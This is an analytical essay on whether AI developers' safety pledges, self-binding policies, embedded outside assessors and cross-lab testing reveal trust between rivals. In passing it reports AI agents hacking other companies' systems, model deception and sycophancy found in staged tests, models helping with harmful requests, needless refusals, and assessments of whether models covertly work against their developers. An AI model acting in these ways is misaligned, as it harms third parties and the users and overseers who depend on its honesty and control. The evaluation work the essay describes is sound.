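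The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80.0%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%, Nvidia scored 50.0%, and Apple scored lowest at 13.3%. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed about themselves, and the companies had not promised to disclose anything apart from the commitment on public reporting, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments.

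Scores varied at least as much between items as between companies:

| Item or commitment | Result |
|---|---|
| Reporting what models can do | All 16 companies |
| Belonging to a forum for sharing information | All 16 companies |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34.4% on average; eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% on average; eleven companies scored zero |
| Sharing non-public information with government | OpenAI and Anthropic only |
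| Running a programme to detect insider threats | Anthropic only |
| Helping citizens to understand AI | No company |

The paper also gives 22.9% for the protection of weights, but the individual scores it reports fit the lower figure. Some companies may protect their weights well but not disclose how, since the details could help thieves. That explanation is less plausible for rewards to outsiders who report flaws, because a company that offers them normally wants people to know.

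The two items that every company met were also among the least demanding. One was reporting what their models can do, a result that Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, noting that such reports are partly advertisements. The other was the item on forums, which all 16 companies met by belonging to a consortium that the US government had set up. Companies averaged 92.2% on the promise to label AI-generated sound and images, but half of them had no models that produced either, so they kept the promise by doing nothing. The eight with such models still averaged 83.9%.

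None of this shows whether signing changed what the companies did. The study has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that never signed. A company that already tested its models and published the results would score well even if signing had no effect on it. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies in future publish a report six months after signing, partly to show what they did that they would not have done otherwise.

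### Why a signature tells a rival little

OpenAI and Apple signed the same text and ended up 70 percentage points apart. A competitor that knew only that both had signed could not have predicted this gap, and would have learned even less about either company's attitude to its rivals.

The organisers of a joint pledge usually want as many signatures as possible, so they have reason to choose terms that nobody will refuse. Zuckerberg described the 2026 text as "an accord that the whole industry could come to", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The text includes a clause on regular meetings about standards, and Zuckerberg signed it although he has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. Amodei, who had called for the industry to coordinate its pace, also signed. Since both men signed, a signature does not show whether the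 signatory supports coordination.

Much of the Accord also consists of measures that a purely selfish developer would want. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that OpenAI faces a class action over one such attack and that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Such a company needs controls against hacking whether or not it cares about its competitors. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) adds that many developers already had internal safety teams.

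Crowell & Moring note that the clause on regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns and that plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. But friendly and hostile developers face much the same legal risk, so a rival can't tell them apart by whether they accept the clause.

Suppose that 98% of cooperative developers and 95% of rivalrous ones would sign a pledge. An observer who thinks a developer is 40% likely to be cooperative should raise that estimate to only 41% if it signs, but lower it to 21% if it refuses. A signature may also be missing because the developer was never asked. If the organisers never approached one in ten developers of each type, a missing signature lowers the estimate only to 35%.

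### Late signers and non-signers

Companies signed the 2023 commitments in three waves, which allows a rough test. The July 2023 group scored 69.0% on average, the September group 44.6%, and Apple, which signed last, 13.3%. Reluctant signers seem to have made worse partners.

The difference in scores between the July and September signers probably has more to do with the kind of company than with its eagerness to sign. Six of the seven July signers now belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and they averaged 74.4%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, the same as Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI, which all signed in September. Several of the September signers largely do not develop models, so a promise to protect model weights hardly applies to them. Apple signed after launching its own AI product and then had only five months to publish evidence, compared with more than 15 for the others.

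Forum members' high scores are evidence that they document their safety work, which a company can do well while trying hard to ruin its competitors. The scores therefore don't show that membership is more informative than its easy entry terms suggest. One of the 30 items rewards companies for belonging to a body that shares information about risks, and Forum members earned it largely by being members, but it is worth only 3.3 points, while the gap between members and other signers is almost 34. The members are also the largest and most closely watched developers, with more staff to write reports and more customers asking for them.

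Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but didn't sign the Accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The heads of the chipmaker AMD and of Palantir didn't sign either. Microsoft's and Amazon's missing signatures are poor evidence of hostility, since both companies belong to the Forum, signed the two earlier texts, and scored higher on the 2023 commitments than Nvidia, which did sign the Accord. Trump may not have asked them to sign, or he may have wanted a shorter list. Without knowing why they didn't sign, a rival should hardly change its opinion of either company.

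xAI changed in the opposite direction. It was a newly founded company in July 2023 and did not sign the White House commitments, and it has stayed out of the Forum, but Musk signed the Accord. A friendlier attitude to other developers could explain this, but so could the attraction of appearing beside the president. A company that had refused in public, and had given its reasons, would be a better test than any of these cases.

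### What a vague pledge can still do

A pledge that reveals nothing when developers sign it can still affect what they do afterwards. Outsiders may use it as a standard for blaming a company, or legislators may build on its text. It may also become a focal point, meaning an arrangement that several parties settle on because it stands out, even if none would have chosen it alone.

The Frontier Model Forum is the best example of a focal point. In the White House text of July 2023, companies committed to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for shared safety standards. The text also mentioned information on "dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to circumvent safeguards". Four of the seven signers launched the Forum the same month, and its information-sharing agreement of March 2025 covers much the same topics as the White House text. The companies may already have been planning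 the Forum, in which case the commitment only recorded their plan. Even so, having a common text probably made it easier for six competitors and their lawyers to agree on what to share.

Blame has had less effect. At the Bletchley summit of November 2023, four developers agreed to let the British government's AI safety institute test their models before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given the institute this access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The promise was specific enough for journalists to check who had kept it. But a month later, when Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry how soon it would press for mandatory commitments, the ministry replied that the voluntary agreements just reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

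Vaguer wording makes it even harder to assign blame. Wang and colleagues had to give Meta credit for protecting children because the commitment was so broad that working with child-safety organisations satisfied it, although encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. When OpenAI presented its agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026 as fulfilling the Accord, the newsletter thezvi likewise accepted that claim as plausible and based its criticism on a separate, more precise promise by Altman.

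The 2023 commitments have so far failed to lead to federal law. The White House called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Trump later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, and three years after the commitments his administration obtained another voluntary text, the Accord, instead of a law. The Accord says only that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Duball describes it as a stopgap while Congress is at an impasse and Trump opposes federal legislation.

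There are some signs that jointly signed commitments have influenced binding rules. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* counts the White House commitments among the existing building blocks for a federal safety regime. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, shares many of the Accord's principles, including outside evaluation. But Crowell & Moring attribute the recent wave of state AI laws to more powerful models and to breaches by AI agents. On that account, accidents did more than pledges to produce binding rules. Companies may also have signed the pledges hoping to avoid such rules.

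### The Accord since September

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who are to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. One of its leaders is the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business claims. The commission could in principle treat a broken public promise as deception, which would create a penalty for breaking the Accord, which has none of its own. But such a case would be hard to bring because the Accord does not specify how good a company's controls must be.

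The first dates came on 3 December, when officials met representatives of the six signers, with SpaceX taking the place of xAI. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to:

- form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026
- announce by the same day how they will introduce their internal controls
- have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027

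The six developers also "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the end of January. These dates make the Accord easier to check. If one developer misses a date that the other five meet, that will show at least that it is badly organised. Meeting the dates shows much less, because a large company can hire an auditor within a month whatever it thinks of its competitors.

The choice of auditor could be more informative. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the auditing industry, calls for rules to stop careless auditors from undercutting thorough ones. Auditors who consider themselves thorough would profit from such rules, but the argument also follows from Spence's model.

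Suppose being trusted is worth 4 to a developer. A strict audit costs a careful developer 1 and a careless one 6, because of the repairs and delays that follow. A lenient audit costs either developer 1. If outsiders can tell the two kinds of audit apart, only the careful developer will choose the strict one. If they can't, the careless developer will hire a lenient auditor and look just as careful. Rules for auditors would therefore let a rival learn which developers are careful, though a careful developer may still want its rivals to fail.

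## Have developers kept the promises that bind themselves alone?

A developer acting alone can promise stricter terms than several competitors would agree to together. The promise constrains the developer only if breaking it would be worse for the developer than keeping it. OpenAI and Anthropic have made several such promises since 2018. None came with a fine or a deposit, so any penalty has to come from staff, customers, investors or the public.

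### OpenAI's Charter and its computing pledge

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI commits to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. AGI here means highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. According to the Charter, a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

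A developer that meant to honor OpenAI's clause would rather help a careful rival win than go on racing, so its enmity would be close to zero in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. But OpenAI itself judges whether a rival is close enough and careful enough, and it has not announced that any rival qualifies. Altman said in November 2026 that he did not know how safe Anthropic's practices were. As long as OpenAI is unsure how safe a rival is, it can go on competing without breaking the clause. The clause has therefore not required OpenAI to give anything up so far, and a breach would be hard to prove.

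The second promise was easier to measure. In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike led the team. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, saying it would integrate the work into its other research. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and Altman conceded that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and never came close to providing 20%.

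The wording leaves OpenAI some room to deny that it broke the promise, since the four years run until July 2027 and it never said how much computing power the team would get in any one year. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the promised amount would have become a smaller share of its computing power as the total grew. If a developer's computing power triples every year, 20% of the original amount is less than 1% of the total after three years.

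Staff imposed the clearest penalty. Leike joined Anthropic the same month, so OpenAI lost a leading safety researcher to a competitor. Investors seem not to have minded. In October 2024 OpenAI raised money at a valuation of $157 billion, up from about $86 billion early that year. The valuation might have been higher had OpenAI kept its word, but any loss was too small to see.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

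OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company requires for models with dangerous capabilities. A clause added in April 2025 allows OpenAI to adjust these requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, then announce the adjustment. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

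A reasonable argument for the clause is that one company's safeguards prevent less harm if criminals can already get the same dangerous capability from another. But the clause could let the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone, because each company that relaxes its rules gives the next one a reason to do the same. Using the clause would not be a breach, so OpenAI would suffer only the embarrassment of announcing it.

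Anthropic made a firmer promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level, and Anthropic would pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic also promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, but according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, it had not published the detailed ASL-4 warning signs it had promised.

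An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Its main version history did not flag the dropped promise, but a marked-up document linked from the same page discussed it. Anthropic had changed the rule seven months before it would have had to comply. The revised policy also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI added a similar clause to its own policy six months later.

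Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training while competitors raced ahead would help nobody. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found the change understandable but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

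Kaplan's argument may well be right, but it also applied in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and competitors were already racing. A promise to pause is valuable mainly because it holds even when pausing would hurt the developer. Dropping the promise did not keep investors away from Anthropic's share listing nine months later.

Version 3.0 replaces the pause with published risk reports, which outsiders can criticise. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on AI doing AI research, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample. Publishing the reports therefore lets outsiders expose weak reasoning, but a critical review does not oblige Anthropic to stop anything.

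Anthropic may face a harder test of its commitment to the policy, which includes a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised in November to publish the company's own view of where it stands against the policy.

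A developer can drop a promise of restraint and still show restraint. Six weeks after version 3.0 of its policy took effect, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, although the policy did not require it to. But rivals can plan more easily when Anthropic has made a promise than when it decides case by case.

### Anthropic's embedded assessors

On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access", a commitment that outsiders could check. This access would let the evaluators verify that Anthropic followed its safety measures, report on incidents and assess models during training. Altman replied the same day that "employee-like access is a great idea, and we will do the same", according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development* (2026).

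Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. That would have been a considerable change, because when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

Both companies seem to have wanted to keep much of that control at first. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report, cites two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion would have stopped evaluators from being embedded at one developer while working at another. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe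 all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had become more flexible by 8 October. Anthropic announced its terms a week later. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly challenge those redactions without revealing the redacted material.

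Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share details when the matter justifies it. METR's team is also isolated from METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

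These terms come close to the pledge, but they apply to only one evaluator. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, which reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier. Anthropic's work with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, is at an early stage, and Faculty has more limited rights.

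Faculty's independence is also open to doubt. Anthropic requires that evaluators not depend on it financially, according to Clubic. METR takes no money from AI companies, but Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to a joint effort on new safeguards, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports. Accenture would have a lot to lose from a quarrel with Anthropic.

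METR's earlier work at Anthropic gives some idea of how the company uses its right to redact. From 12 August to 29 October, under an arrangement separate from the embedded team, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic let METR publish this estimate two weeks before its share listing, while Amodei was calling for a slower pace. But it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could serve as a roadmap for other developers. A developer would have made those redactions whether it feared a dangerous race or simply wanted to win.

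In November Amodei proposed putting embedded evaluators into law. Anthropic has so far delivered most of what it promised to one credible evaluator. It is too early to know whether the access is permanent.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, nine weeks after Altman's pledge. thezvi sets out the terms:

| Assessor | What it examines | Length | What it may publish |
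|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with a team of six | Two reports, with OpenAI able to request redactions of confidential information |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and error | A first phase on that run; a second assessment awaits agreement on scope | Findings, after redactions |
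| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | No fixed length announced | Lessons and findings as the work goes on |

The work is substantial, and OpenAI provides unreleased models, training data and monitoring records for parts of it. But Altman had promised to do "the same" as Anthropic, which meant permanent, employee-level access. The assessors have narrow tasks, most of which last weeks or months. As thezvi points out, none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, although such checks were the first purpose Amodei named. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment was narrower than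 METR had proposed.

Access to people is also limited. Apollo's assessors may talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argues that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

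Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired regard the agreements as a retreat. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He called Altman's promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. He says nobody had a good answer.

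OpenAI says that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the access is deep and covers the tools that matter most for judging safety claims.

Some of the critics have their own disputes with OpenAI. The three researchers lost their jobs, reportedly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI. But the critics' main objections rest on terms that OpenAI and Apollo published, and those terms fall short of employee-level access. The terms are still better than METR's in June, since OpenAI cannot redact an Apollo finding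 merely because it is unfavourable.

Altman set no deadline, so OpenAI can still keep his promise. The planned second round with Transluce, which includes broader access, will be an early sign of whether it intends to. So far the shortfall has brought OpenAI bad publicity. California sued OpenAI the same week, but according to ITPro the suit is about its safety record and culture, not Altman's pledge.

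### Why a developer can escape its own promise

A developer that can rewrite a promise never has to break it. Suppose a developer would lose 10 units of value in staff and customers by breaking a safety policy, but only 2 by amending it first, because few people read revisions. If the developer would gain 5 by ignoring the policy, it will amend the policy. A rival should therefore treat the penalty as 2, even though an open breach would bring a loss of 10. Anthropic's change to the ASL-4 rule fits this pattern, although Anthropic may have had good technical reasons for it.

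A notice period of, say, a year before changes took effect would help, because a developer would usually have to announce them before it knew how much it could gain. A second party with the power to refuse changes would help more. When OpenAI restructured from a company under non-profit control into a public benefit corporation, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions from it, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). One requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security. OpenAI can quietly rewrite its own policy but not a written agreement with a state, though a rival would still need to know how strictly the state will enforce the agreement.

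Embedded assessors can also make promises harder to break, because they can report breaches that outsiders would not see. This works best if they are allowed to check whether a developer follows its own policy, the task missing from OpenAI's agreements.

### Does an escape clause measure distrust?

OpenAI's clause on rivals' safeguards and Anthropic's condition about its lead are weaker evidence of distrust than they might seem, because a developer's decision to add such a clause also depends on how much it stands to lose.

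Suppose a developer would lose 10 units if it stayed bound while a rival dropped its safeguards, and would lose 1 unit of credibility by adding an escape clause. The clause is worth adding if the developer thinks the chance of a rival dropping its safeguards is above 10%. If it would lose only 2 units by staying bound, the chance would have to be above 50%. A developer with a lot to lose may therefore add the clause even if it trusts its rivals quite well.

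OpenAI's clause is also more likely to apply the more rivals it has, because the clause covers the release of a dangerous system by any other frontier developer. If there are five rivals and OpenAI is 95% confident that each won't release one, the chance that at least one will is still about 23%, assuming they act independently. One careless newcomer could justify the clause even if OpenAI had complete confidence in Anthropic and Google.

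Anthropic's condition has even less to do with trust, because it depends on how far ahead Anthropic is. A company with a large lead can pause without losing much, whatever it thinks of its competitors. A competitor that keeps training has not necessarily broken its word, because the Seoul commitments let each developer judge its own safeguards. Anthropic may expect its rivals to continue because it thinks they will break those commitments or will sincerely consider their models safe.

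An escape clause can support cooperation, because a rival has less to gain by dropping its safeguards first if it knows others will respond. OpenAI's clause is only a weak deterrent, because OpenAI says it would still keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. A clause that exempted particular rivals would be more informative. If OpenAI promised to keep its requirements whatever Anthropic released, it would be accepting a risk because of its confidence in Anthropic.

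## What does letting a rival test one's models show?

For a developer, letting a competitor search its models for faults seems riskier than signing a pledge. OpenAI and Anthropic let each other do this in June and early July 2025. How much the exercise reveals about their intentions depends on what each company let the other see that an ordinary customer could not.

### The 2025 exercise

Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's models and published their findings on 27 August 2025. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's parallel report (OpenAI, 2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already public, and the testers used the same API as paying customers. Both companies relaxed some of the safety filters around their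 models because the filters would have interrupted the tests.

Each company chose its own tests and used its internal tools with few changes. The companies exchanged results before publication to avoid serious misunderstandings. Neither report mentions a right to block the other's publication, and both contain unflattering findings.

The two companies did not have quite equal access to each other's models. Bowman and colleagues could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, whereas OpenAI quotes passages of Opus 4's reasoning. The difference may only reflect what each company's API normally displayed.

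Newer models have long since replaced all six, so the main findings are now history:

| Subject | Tester | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, without web search | OpenAI | The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. o3 and o4-mini answered far more often but made more errors. |
| Deception in 13 staged scenarios, 100 runs each | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 deceived least. There was almost no difference between the two companies. |
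| Help with clearly harmful requests | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped. Opus 4 resisted more, and Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3. |
| Sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user | Anthropic | Every model except o3 had some trouble. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially prone to encouraging delusions. |
| Needless refusals in extreme scenarios | Anthropic | o3 refused in about 4% of conversations and Sonnet 4 in less than 1%. |

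On questions about real people, however, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, despite its errors. On a set of short factual questions, o3 and both Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers, so the Claude models were more cautious but no more accurate when they did answer.

Both companies warned against using the results as a ranking. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, and in about 6% of its test conversations GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools. OpenAI had developed most of its deception scenarios against its own smaller models.

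Bowman and colleagues also reported that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. A developer that cared only about winning customers would have preferred to omit that. But each company had seen the other's results in advance and could have answered an unfair report with a harsh one. Even two hostile developers would therefore have had a reason to be fair.

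### What each side paid and gained

Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that coordinating with another developer on such tests "demands substantial logistical investment", and they expected it to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing. They thought publishing test materials for anyone to use would reach more developers. OpenAI found the tests "overall straightforward to run", though it wanted more standard tools. Neither company gave a figure for staff time. A rivalrous developer would need about as many hours as a cooperative one, so the effort alone reveals little about whether a developer is cooperative.

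Having their models' weaknesses exposed was potentially more damaging to the companies. Anthropic told the public that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had given detailed help to simulated users who asked about drugs, bombs and terrorist attacks. But OpenAI had launched GPT-5 three weeks earlier, so it could present these as older models' faults, which it had already reduced. Anthropic likewise reported that Opus 4.1, which it tested after the exercise, was much better at resisting misuse than Opus 4. The timing made publication less embarrassing for both companies, though they may not have planned it.

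The company under test also learns how its competitor looks for faults. This probably gave away little in 2025, because Anthropic was already releasing much of its test material to other developers, and OpenAI had designed its deception scenarios with Apollo Research, an outside organisation. A more thorough exercise might require the companies to share more know-how. To avoid the errors with tools, for instance, OpenAI's engineers would have had to show Anthropic's how to get the best performance from OpenAI's models.

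In return, each company had its models tested for free by experts with different habits. Anthropic's tests covered subjects that OpenAI did not normally prioritise, such as whether a model would report its user's wrongdoing to outsiders. Anthropic learned about limitations in its own models and improved its tools. Both companies also earned praise for openness. iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests* called the exercise "a rare moment of cooperation".

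### Marginal exposure

A rival can test a public model without its developer's cooperation. Anthropic describes a study that tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on more than 300,000 difficult scenarios, apparently without any joint exercise. OpenAI also ran prompts about self-harm, defamation and child sexual abuse material on Claude to compare it with OpenAI's own models, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*.

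The exposure that counts as a cost is therefore only the marginal exposure, meaning what the rival learns beyond what it could learn as a customer:

| What the rival could examine | As a customer | In the 2025 exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Public models with their usual filters | Yes | Yes |
| Public models with some filters relaxed | No | Yes |
| Unreleased models | No | No |
| Model weights, training data and source code | No | No |

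Only the second row differs. A competitor that tests with relaxed filters can learn how much of a product's safety comes from the model and how much from the filters around it. That is useful to a company designing its own safeguards, but much less useful than an early look at the next model.

Marginal exposure matters for signalling because a developer with strong enmity minds a rival's gain more than one with weak enmity does. Suppose that a developer loses *e* times whatever the rival gains from the test, where *e* is its level of enmity, including the business it expects to lose. Let *e* be 0.25 for a cooperative developer and 0.75 for a rivalrous one, and let free testing and praise be worth 2 to either. These invented numbers give the following results:

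| Value to the rival of the marginal exposure | Cooperative developer's net gain | Rivalrous developer's net gain | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 1.25 | Both |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | Only the cooperative one |
| 10 | −0.5 | −5.5 | Neither |

The test separates the two types of developer only if the extra knowledge is worth between about 2.7 and 8 to the rival. The 2025 exercise almost certainly belongs in the first row, so either type would have taken part. An observer who forgot to subtract what any customer can learn might put it in the second row.

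### Anthropic withdraws OpenAI's access

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude after the tests but before the reports. The decision became public on 1 August 2025. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) quotes Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty, who said that OpenAI's technical staff had broken Anthropic's terms by using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before GPT-5 launched. The terms prohibit reverse engineering and using Claude to develop competing products, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*.

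OpenAI's chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard in the industry. She called Anthropic's decision to withdraw access disappointing, given that OpenAI's API remained open to Anthropic. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the withdrawal had nothing to do with the joint tests. TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reports that it affected a different team at OpenAI.

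Nulty added that Anthropic would still give OpenAI access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations". This limit is hard to enforce, because a company that measures how well Claude writes code can use the result to improve a competing product. The Decoder notes that Anthropic did not fully clarify the exception.

Anthropic's cooperation with OpenAI on safety during an open dispute would be stronger evidence of trust if Anthropic had exposed something new after the dispute began. But when Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking its rules, the testing had been over for weeks and only publication of the joint findings remained. Anthropic went ahead with publication, but pulling out would have made it look as if it had something to hide. It also left a way open for further tests, but this gave OpenAI only what Anthropic itself called standard practice, and refusing would have invited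 the charge that Anthropic feared scrutiny. OpenAI likewise gave up little by not retaliating, since Anthropic was a paying customer.

The dispute helps narrow down why the companies cooperated. General goodwill is an unlikely reason for two companies to cooperate while one accuses the other of misconduct. That leaves a shared interest in safer models, or trust limited to particular people. There is some evidence of such trust. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic who took part in the exercise, told TechCrunch that he would like OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access to Claude. He evidently trusted them to use it properly, but his wish did not bind the executives who control access. The episode is therefore fair evidence of trust between the two research teams, but weak evidence of trust between the companies.

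### Did the companies repeat the exercise?

In August 2025, Carlini hoped that such tests would become regular practice. According to iAfrica, both companies planned to extend them to bias and to how models respond to mental health problems, and hoped that Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta would do something similar.

On 21 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two companies had come close to a second agreement. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) explains that it would have been legally binding. Each company would have received API access to the other's commercial models and promised not to keep data from the tests.

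Press accounts disagree about what happened to the proposed deal between OpenAI and Anthropic. Rai and Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* describes negotiations that were still going on. Three days after The Information's original report, Ehsan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the deal had reached the contracts stage and then fallen through. Ehsan's version fits the original report better, since The Information wrote that the companies had "neared" a deal in "the recent past".

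Ehsan concludes that voluntary safety agreements in general fall into a structural trap. A single failed negotiation is weak evidence for that, especially since the same two companies had completed a voluntary exercise a year earlier. It is also unclear which company, if either, ended the talks. A rival could learn something from a refusal to accept so little exposure, but only if it knew who refused and whether the reason was legal, practical or competitive.

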